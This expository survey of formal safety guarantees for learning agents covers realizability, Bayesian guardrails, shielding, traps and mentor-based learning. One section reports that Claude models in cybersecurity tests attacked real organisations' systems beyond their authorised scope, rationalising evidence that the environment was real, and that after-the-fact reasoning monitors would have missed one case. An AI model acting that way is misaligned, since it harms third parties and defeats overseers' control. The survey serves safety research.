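Suppose a cat lives beside the slippery floor. On one move in a thousand, whichever way the robot tries to go, the cat knocks it two cells south, or as far as the wall. The cat's habits never change, so the environment is stationary, but the model in the proof includes only intended moves and one-cell slides. The top row was a good route only because the robot had to slide twice to get from there into a hole. The cat can knock it that far in one move, so a robot following the top-row policy now falls into a hole on about 1.1% of its trips, which exceeds the 1% limit.

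The proof assumed a closed environment, meaning that the model includes everything that can happen in it. For a learning agent that considers many models at once, the matching assumption is realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. Both assumptions are independent of stationarity. For example, a floor that wears down a little each day has changing rules but is closed for a model that includes the wear, while the cat's floor is open even though its rules are fixed.

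Longer observation doesn't always expose the gap. Suppose the robot's log records only whether each move went as intended. The learner then counts the cat's shoves as slides, its estimate of the slide probability settles at 5.1%, and its model predicts a fall on 0.82% of trips. More data make that prediction more precise without correcting it. If the log records exact positions, the first shove produces an observation to which every hypothesis assigned probability zero, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. This failure is better because the agent can detect it, although a robot shoved into a hole will detect it only after falling. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues more generally that accurate predictions alone do not show a world model to be safe, and that its errors can persist through updates.

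### Bounding harm without knowing the true theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives up stationarity and keeps only realizability for a guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. Several theories may fit the data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A guardrail that follows the majority may allow an action that the correct theory predicts is harmful. If it instead uses the highest risk estimate from any of the theories, that estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

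The method replaces the committee with a countable set of theories, each with a prior weight. After every observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The resulting weight is the theory's posterior. Each theory also assigns a probability of harm to every action in every context.

When the data are i.i.d., the true theory has a positive prior and no two theories define the same distribution, the posterior of the true theory converges to 1. From some observation N onwards, it is therefore larger than the posterior of any other theory. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. If it picks a theory other than the true one, that theory has a smaller posterior, so it must assign a higher probability to harm. Either way, the chosen theory's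 harm probability is at least as high as the true risk. This guarantee is asymptotic, because the theorem doesn't specify how large N is and the bound may fail before then.

The result for non-i.i.d. data is more useful. It treats a theory as a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations, so a theory can describe a floor that wears down or an agent whose policy changes. The true theory is no longer guaranteed to end up with the highest posterior probability, but the proof shows that its posterior rarely falls by much. The proof does this by tracking W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior.

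Suppose the robot really slides on 5% of its moves, the only rival theory says 50%, and each theory starts with a weight of one half, so W = 2. After a slide, the truth's weight drops to 1/11 and W rises to 11. After a normal move, its weight rises to 0.655 and W falls to 1.526. Since slides happen 5% of the time, the expected value of W after one move is

0.05 × 11 + 0.95 × 1.526 = 2,

which is where it started. The same cancellation works for any rival, because the observations that favour the rival are rarer under the truth in exactly the proportion by which they favour it. A quantity that never increases in expectation is called a supermartingale. A gambler in a fair game has at most a one in twenty chance of ever multiplying the stake by twenty, and Ville's inequality (1939) extends this limit to every supermartingale that can't be negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the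 posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior, however long the agent runs.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if the theory's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The main theorem (Proposition 4.5) then states:

**If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability given by any theory the guardrail keeps.**

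The guardrail blocks an action if this highest probability exceeds a threshold C. Its proof assumes that the true theory is in the set with a prior above zero, and the size of that prior determines how cautious the guardrail has to be. The proof doesn't require the environment or the agent's policy to stay the same.

### One theory in twenty million

If the truth has a prior of one in a million and δ is 0.05, α must be below 5 in 100 million. That prior is not especially low. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a theory with a 20-bit description has about that prior, and 20 bits is less than three letters of ordinary text.

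With α just under this limit, the guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior is at least one in twenty million, and any of them can block an action. Data can remove some of the theories that overestimate the risk. A theory that puts the slide probability at 10% instead of 5%, and starts with the same prior as the truth, can no longer block actions after about 1,000 moves. But a theory may agree with the truth about everything the agent has seen and still predict disaster from an action the agent has never tried. The guardrail then blocks that action, so the agent can't make the observation that would count against the theory. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

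Choosing α is also difficult in practice, because its upper limit depends on the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is. Engineers can reduce α to be safe, but this gives more theories a veto.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that the agent can see, each either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. The reward for pulling an arm is the number of its features that pay, plus random noise. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but it ends early if a single reward exceeds a set limit, which makes the machine explode. The arms that pay best are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the true list is certain to be among those it considers.

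They ran 10,000 episodes with several guardrails and thresholds. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. Taking these risks increased the agent's reward until explosions happened early enough to reduce it. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like a simpler one that averages all theories' harm estimates, weighted by posterior probability, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

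The theorem guarantees nothing at these middling values. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem applies only when α is below about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. At values that small, the agent does almost nothing. In practice, when α was large, the guardrail overestimated harm far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for actions that weren't very dangerous. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, large values of α usually led to underestimates.

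Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the threshold C was as loose as 10%, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

### When the true theory is missing

Bengio and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong without realizability. An agent watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two theories, one in which heads has probability p and one in which it has probability 1 − p. The posterior swings back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each false theory in turn.

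The odds between the two theories swing widely. If p is 0.6, each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the gap between heads and tails is typically about 100, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for one false theory over the other. If one theory predicts that an action is safe and the other that it is deadly, even a guardrail with an α of 5 in 100 million will keep only one of them, and which one it keeps depends on how the coin has landed lately.

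If the data are i.i.d. and one theory's predictions are closest to the truth in relative entropy, the posterior settles on that theory. This is why the robot came to believe that the slide probability was 5.1%. The closest theory is the best available predictor of what the agent observes, but it may be wrong about rare harms because they make up so little of the data. A failure in the process that records harm causes a related problem, which falls under fixed objectives.

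A larger set of theories is more likely to contain the true one, but each theory then gets a smaller share of the prior on average, so α has to be lower and more of the pessimistic theories can block an action. Bengio and colleagues hope to eventually remove the need for the set to contain the true theory by proving bounds for partial theories, which would explain only the part of the world that matters for a decision. They leave this as an open problem, along with the errors of the neural networks that would have to estimate the posteriors in practice.

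### Shields and the models behind them

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shield is a program built from a safety specification and an abstract model of the environment. It either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice. The proof concerns only the shield, so the learner can be a neural network that nobody understands.

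In its strictest form, the construction works backwards from the harm. On the slippery floor, it first marks the three holes as unsafe, then repeatedly marks any cell where every action might lead to an unsafe cell. It marks the three cells directly above the holes, because the robot can slide south from them whatever it does, and then the three cells above those. Only the leftmost and rightmost columns remain unmarked, so the robot has to stay on the left, as it does under any guarantee that holds with certainty.

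If the model also includes a cat that can push the robot one cell in any direction, the robot can end up above a hole from either of the outer columns. The construction therefore marks those cells too, and the shield has nothing left to permit. If the engineers leave the cat out, their proof is valid only for a floor without a cat. Probabilistic shields, like those of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, avoid this dilemma by allowing a small risk, but the engineers still have to know that such pushes are possible and set an upper bound on how often they happen.

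*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) finds that methods for verifying agents during learning all rest on strong assumptions. Some need an accurate, explicit model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment, some need its full dynamics, and others do not scale to large problems. The difficulty also appears in a newer type of system, the robot planner described in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026). A verifier checks the planner's proposals against a fixed set of logical rules called the "Book of Laws". The system can learn new facts, such as that there is now a cat in the room, but it can't learn new laws, such as a general rule about what cats do to robots.

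### An agent inside its own environment

A real agent cannot hold a complete model of the world, because it is part of the world it acts on. The model would have to include every detail of the agent, including the model itself. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises this as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Traditional theories of rational action instead treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out.

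Counting shows the size problem. An agent's n bits of memory have 2ⁿ possible configurations. A world that consists of that memory and one light bulb has 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible states. The agent has too few configurations to give each state its own description, so it can't keep a complete record of the state of even this world.

Despite this argument, an agent can still know a good deal about itself. A program can contain a full copy of its own source code, and the rules of a world can be much shorter than a description of its state. Self-prediction is a separate problem, because if an agent predicts its next move and then does the opposite, no model can make the prediction correct. Realizability is even harder to achieve when there are other agents. For two Bayesian agents to include each other among their hypotheses, each must consider an agent that is itself weighing hypotheses about the other.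 MIRI calls the general difficulty the "grain of truth" problem.

Engineers can still prove that a robot avoids three holes, because the robot's memory doesn't affect where the holes are. Leaving the agent's workings out of the model matters when they affect the risk of harm. For example, if planning drains the battery that powers the brakes, a model that omits the agent's computation also omits a cause of accidents.

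### Modelling only what matters

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of Guaranteed Safe AI requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification, but it can leave out other effects. Where feasible, the model should also over-approximate these relevant effects, meaning it should allow everything that can really happen and possibly more.

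Over-approximation allows a model to be sound even when the exact probabilities are unknown. If the true slide probability is 5%, a model that allows any value from 0 to 5.5% is sound, and the verifier can still approve the top-row policy. A model that allows any value up to 10% is also sound, but the verifier has to reject the policy. Widening the model makes it more likely to include the truth but leaves fewer policies the verifier can approve. The guardrail's choice of α involved the same trade-off.

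Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterministic models for people, whom nobody can predict accurately. Such a model lists possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification against each one. They also rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The ranking starts with no model and rises through black-box simulators, causal models audited by experts, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physics. At the top is a specification that holds in every possible world, which needs no model. One system can combine these approaches, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its social surroundings.

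Proponents of formal guarantees offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, so a more uncertain model gives a weaker guarantee. Second, if an AI system were dangerous because it could reliably carry out complicated plans, it would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

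The reply about dangerous planners is the weakest. An agent can carry out a plan if its model is mostly right about that plan, because it can correct mistakes on the way. But a guarantee needs a model that covers everything that might go wrong under any plan the verifier permits, and omitting one relevant object, such as a cat, is enough to invalidate it. The reply about shared assumptions is correct, but it only shows that other approaches have the same problem.

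### The dispute over world models

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the fullest criticism. Its central example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs could not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars use formal methods but can't prove that the cars won't crash.

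Dickson argues that the harms people fear most from AI involve human bodies and minds, which science can't model in enough detail. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even with a perfect model, nobody could easily check that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

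Some of these figures matter less than they seem to. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the main reply from a supporter, argues that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A verifier can prove that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without knowing the exact temperature or the position of every molecule. The reply suggests that a verifier could likewise reject any virus with a protein that would let it into a human cell, without simulating a body. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the biology behind such proposals is far beyond current science and compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

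Omohundro, a co-author of both papers that Dickson criticises, answers in a comment on the reply that a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and engineers would prove that a synthesis machine can't make anything else. He says nobody was proposing to determine automatically which sequences are safe. The machine's output is a much better candidate for a proof, because the machine and the list form a nearly closed environment. The board would still have to answer the open question of what a sequence does to a human body.

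The supporters' reply also relies on monitoring the environment for departures from the model and switching to a cautious backup system when one occurs. In one such design, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still recover over the next few steps, which is easier than proving that the main controller is always safe. A commenter who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection goes too far, because a guarantee is conditional and it makes sense to monitor its conditions. However, harm can still occur before the monitor detects a departure, as it would with the cat.

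The reply also quotes Tom Dietterich's objection that safety in an open world can't be proved because a proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Over-approximation needs only a set of possibilities that includes the real one, not correct probabilities. But assuming that the set includes the real one is still assuming realizability, which no proof inside the model can establish.

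The two sides disagree less about scope than their tone suggests. The reply accepts that the approach doesn't suit problems that depend on what individual people do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. It recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics. The same commenter complains that supporters point to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and to powerful AI in general when they argue that guarantees are important.

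Supporters' most recent statements put more weight on the assumptions. ARIA, a British research funding agency, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI that develops these ideas. ARIA (2025) announced that, because general AI models had improved faster than expected, it would expand its modelling and verification tools instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, added in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely.

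The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where people write the rules of the systems they want to verify. Ammann doesn't present this as a concession to the critics, but the document says that as AI makes proofs easier to find, trust comes to depend on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people have to audit. Dickson made a similar point in 2024, accepting that AI would help prove theorems but doubting that it would help as much with modelling.

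### Learning the model and checking it together

If nobody can write a sufficient model in advance, the agent might build one as it goes and have a verifier check each version. Delgrange proposes this for agents in open environments and gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot. After training in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts it has never seen also use that route. The verifier would track how reliable the model is in each region and mark the shortcut as uncertified because the robot has little experience there.

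When the robot encounters something entirely new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model writes a small program that describes how the new situation might work. A verifier checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples, the language model revises the program, and the robot gathers more data. So far this is only a research agenda. Delgrange warns that errors in the model or the specification may grow as the loop repeats.

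*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) points out that people can read a model written as a program and check whether it is coherent, whereas they can only infer whether the model inside a neural network is coherent. However, a coherent program can still describe the environment incorrectly. The verifier finds contradictions between the program and the specification, but only interaction with the environment can reveal what both have left out.

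*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot planner that expands its model when it meets something the model doesn't represent. In a long block-stacking task, it replanned about 38.5% less often than planners that relied on a language model alone, with only slightly more computing time per step. The paper also notes that proving a task impossible in an open world is generally intractable, since there may always be an object or method the planner hasn't considered. Proving a harm impossible is difficult for the same reason. Expanding the model after a surprise prepares an agent better for the next one only if the agent can recover from the first, so theorems about such learning tend to assume that the environment has no traps, meaning situations with no recovery.

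### A simulation connected to the internet

In 2026, a false closure assumption led to breaches of several real systems. In September, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers gave each model a fictional scenario and a piece of secret information to retrieve from a target machine. They told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet.

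Like a formal guarantee, the informal case for running the tests drew its conclusion from an assumption, in this case that every machine the models could reach was part of the exercise. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that come with the released versions, which is standard in such tests and does little harm if that assumption holds. It was false here, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner's environment had been isolated as intended.

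The models' own errors differed from the robot's. The robot had no hypothesis that included the cat, whereas the models could consider that the internet might be real, and some did. One spent a long time testing this and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake, but when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary, and in reruns it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

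Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first report, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment withdrew that view, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The misconfiguration that let the models reach real systems therefore doesn't fully explain why they attacked them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported, in which testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. That case also involved unauthorised actions, but nobody had wrongly assumed that the model was isolated.

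Testing before release had not revealed the problem. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its permitted scope. The company has since added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

It also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

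## Recoverable mistakes: environments without traps

Most proofs about agents that learn by trial and error assume that the environment has no traps, such as a hole that a robot can never leave. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time once the agent has reached it. An irreversible move therefore does not always lead to a trap. For example, a robot that gets locked out of one corridor is not in a trap if it can earn just as much reward in the next one.

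There are two common ways to exclude traps. One is to assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that from any state some policy can take the agent to any other. Cheung and colleagues' regret bound relies on this assumption. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) call such environments ergodic (other authors use the word for a stricter condition) and point out that they contain no real danger. The other way is to return the agent to the start after every episode, so that a mistake can affect at most the rest of that episode.

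In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured how much learning agents depend on such resets. In one simulation, a robot arm pushes an object across a table toward a goal. As the goal moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets, but stayed at zero for agents with them. In a simpler navigation task, several methods designed for safety or for learning without resets also got trapped. One method that plans with a learned world model got trapped while exploring, but its final policy avoided the trap.

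The same study pairs each task with a reversible version. In the reversible table task, a shelf within the arm's reach catches whatever falls. Objects left the table just as often, but no run ended in a trap. Shaik and Venkataraman treat this as proof that irreversibility caused the failures, but the absence of traps is largely true by definition, since an object on the shelf doesn't count as lost.

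### Heaven or Hell

Traps matter partly because an agent can't find out where they are without entering them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, using the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, left and right, and has tried neither. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a state that gives 0 forever. The agent has no information about which is which.

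Suppose an algorithm goes left with probability p. If Hell is on the left, the agent ends up there with probability p, and if Hell is on the right, with probability 1 − p. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so in at least one of the two environments the agent loses at least half of the available reward on average. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent can only learn where Hell is by picking a side, and it may then be trapped. An agent that could wait instead would avoid Hell, but if waiting earns nothing, it would also miss all the reward in Heaven.

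Any guarantee of a good result therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the agent can recover from its mistakes, knows something about the environment in advance, or has someone to ask.

### Optimal in Hell

Some theorems allow traps but compare the agent with a policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up. Kosoy describes a version of regret for episodes without resets that compares the agent in each episode with the best policy from the state in which that episode begins. If a robot falls into a hole it can't escape, it has no regret in later episodes, because no policy could get it out. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

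Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define optimality in the long run in a similar way. Let h be everything that has happened so far, V\*(h) the expected future reward of the best policy from that point, and V(h) the expected future reward of the agent's own policy, with later rewards counting for less in both. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0

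as time goes on, in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero on average, which still permits infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

Both values are calculated from h, so once the agent is in Hell, V\*(h) and V(h) are both zero. With no gap between them, the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and say that the problem seems unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

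They also proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable deterministic environment, at least for computable ways of discounting the future. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later described an agent that meets the standard by exploring with a probability that shrinks over time. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter then showed that if the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself.

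The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it drives towards a hole five times and then gives up for good. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which the sixth attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent has to approach optimal behaviour in that environment too, so it can't give up for good while the opportunity keeps coming back. If every attempt carries at least some fixed chance of destruction, the chance of surviving them all is zero.

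"Incapacitated" also covers mild cases, such as a robot behind a sturdy fence. The theorem applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward may decide at some point that exploring further isn't worth the risk. It then loses asymptotic optimality, but this looks like a good trade.

### Safe eventually

An agent that does irreparable harm on its first day and behaves perfectly afterwards still counts as asymptotically safe. The forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that stronger guarantees are hard to prove. It considers an agent that learns human values from its observations. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince this agent that every human would be better off dead, and cosmic rays could flip the bits needed to write that sequence into its memory. The probability of this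 is tiny but above zero, so the probability that the agent stays safe for its whole lifetime is less than 1.

This rules out a guarantee that holds with certainty (δ = 0), but not a probabilistic one. A commenter objected that the post's title goes too far, since it should be possible to prove that the agent is close to optimal by a given time with high probability. The post itself treats cosmic rays as an acceptable risk. For most purposes, engineers need a small upper limit on the probability of disaster over the whole run, which cosmic rays don't rule out.

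Kosoy replied in the same thread that delegative reinforcement learning is already safe in more than the asymptotic sense. To extend such results, Kosoy suggested assuming that some baseline policy never strays so far from the best course that it can't get back. Another participant answered that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy responded that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences. That may well be true of single actions, but an agent takes so many that it could still eventually take one of the exceptions.

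### Rare risks in long runs

Small risks of catastrophe compound over a long run, just as small errors in a world model do. An agent that faces a 1 in 10,000 risk at each step has about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. For a 99% chance, the risk must be no more than about 1 in a million per step.

It isn't enough for the average risk to fall towards zero as the agent learns. Suppose the risk is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. The chance of surviving n steps is then

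1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

Suppose an agent's risk of catastrophe is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. Over 10,000 steps its average risk is below 0.1%, but its chance of survival is only 1 in 10,001. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the chance of survival never drops below one half. A bound on catastrophe therefore has to limit the total risk, whereas ordinary regret bounds show only that the average loss per step goes to zero.

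### Asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The goal is that, as the length T of the run grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero.

The first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one.

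In an example of their construction, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action has a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The run lasts a million steps, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions. It can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it gets about 450,000 steps wrong. Each mistake carries only a small risk, 1 in 40,000 on average, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival.

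The agent fails because it can't infer anything about one section from an answer in another. The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class. One standard measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The class of policies that take one action below some threshold and the other action above it has a VC dimension of 1. If the mentor's policy is in this class, a thousand questions at random inputs would typically leave only about 20 of the 10,000 sections in doubt.

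The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this approach to MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. The proof starts from an easy problem and turns its solution into solutions for harder ones, in three reductions:

1. In the easy problem, the agent predicts the mentor's action and learns the right answer after every step. An algorithm for this can also manage with answers on a random sample of k steps, if it ignores the steps in between. The limit on its expected mistakes is the limit for a run of k steps, multiplied by T/k.
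2. To avoid catastrophe, the agent also checks whether its situation is familiar. It looks for the nearest earlier state in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take, and asks for help if that state is further away than a distance ε. Otherwise it goes ahead. If the risk of following old advice rises by at most L per unit of distance, each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. The total extra risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes, and a smaller ε for longer runs makes it go to zero.
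3. An algorithm that keeps the total extra risk below r in every problem of this kind also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP with traps, losing at most (T + 1) × r. The reason is that small extra risks keep the states the agent visits statistically close to those the mentor would visit. Since r shrinks as T grows, the loss grows more slowly than T.

This regret bound is much more informative about safety than bounds that count an agent in Hell as optimal, because it compares the agent with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. When a single number describes the state, the bound is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million steps, that is about 32,000, so if we also ignore constants, the agent's chance of going to Hell at the start is at most about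 3%. With more dimensions, the exponent moves closer to 1 and the bound becomes less informative.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem for MDPs depends on all of the following:

- The mentor answers every question before the agent has to act, and follows one fixed policy. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent's performance is only guaranteed to approach theirs.
- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class is learnable. Either it has finite VC dimension and the next state is never too concentrated in a small region, or it has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that removes the limit on concentration.
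- The agent observes the complete state, and the transition probabilities stay fixed.
- There is a measure of distance between states under which advice for one state remains nearly as good in similar ones, and the agent can compute the distances it needs without error.
- The agent knows the length of the run in advance, because ε and the number of questions depend on it.

Plaut and colleagues write that a standard trick removes the last requirement. The agent guesses the run's length, and whenever the run outlasts the guess, the agent doubles it and restarts the algorithm. This works when mistakes are recoverable, but it is hard to see how it could work for catastrophes. An agent that doesn't know T takes the same risks in its first hundred steps whether the run lasts a thousand steps or a million. Unless those hundred steps are free of risk, its total risk can't go to zero as T grows. Starting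 with a very long guess would keep the total risk small, which may be good enough in practice.

### Two Bayesian alternatives

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and a human advisor's policy. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. But it takes an action itself only if the advisor might also take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The agent also discards hypotheses that become too improbable, which creates a small risk of discarding the true one.

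The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state. Under these assumptions, the agent approaches the best possible policy, not just the advisor's. If it plans about H steps ahead, its regret is of order H^(3/4) and it delegates to the advisor on the order of H^(1/4) times. For H of one million, H^(1/4) is only about 32, but the constants are large. Even with ten hypotheses, the worst-case regret bound is vacuous at that horizon if we set its unspecified constant to 1.

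Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe this agent as taking an action only in states where it has already seen the advisor take it. But Kosoy says in the forum thread that the agent can act in a state it has never visited, as long as its hypotheses agree about what the advisor might do there. The published algorithm supports Kosoy's explanation.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite set of hypotheses, as well as environments in which the same state never recurs. Its pessimistic agent collects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. The agent defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when the worst-case reward is zero whatever the agent does.

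Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for example the destruction of the building. One of the agent's models matches the true environment exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one, so its probability remains a fixed fraction c of the true model's probability. The true model's probability rarely falls far, by the same argument that supports Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. If β is close enough to 1, the zero-reward model probably stays among those the agent considers. The worst-case reward for causing E is then zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

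With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true model's prior probability, the agent goes its whole lifetime without causing E for the first time. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is or know how long it will run. But the agent has to be extremely cautious. If w is one in a million, c is one in a thousand and the engineers accept a 1% risk, the agent has to consider models that cover all but one part in 100 billion of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, so that w is larger when the agent takes over.

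The theorem also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, so the same pessimism discourages the agent from being the first to do something useful. Once E has happened, the theorem gives no guarantee against it happening again. The agent's performance is guaranteed to match the mentor's only in the limit, and the calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple. As with the guardrail, the proof assumes the true environment is among the hypotheses.

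### Where the mentor doesn't help

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain. It starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and abstains when a situation is too unfamiliar or its evidence already shows that acting would be harmful. Its average regret goes to zero if inputs are i.i.d. and the reward changes at a limited rate as the input changes. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve this if every input is too far from the familiar ones, since there is no safe way to begin learning. The method requires abstaining to be harmless, so it suits a robot that can stand still but not an aircraft in mid-flight.

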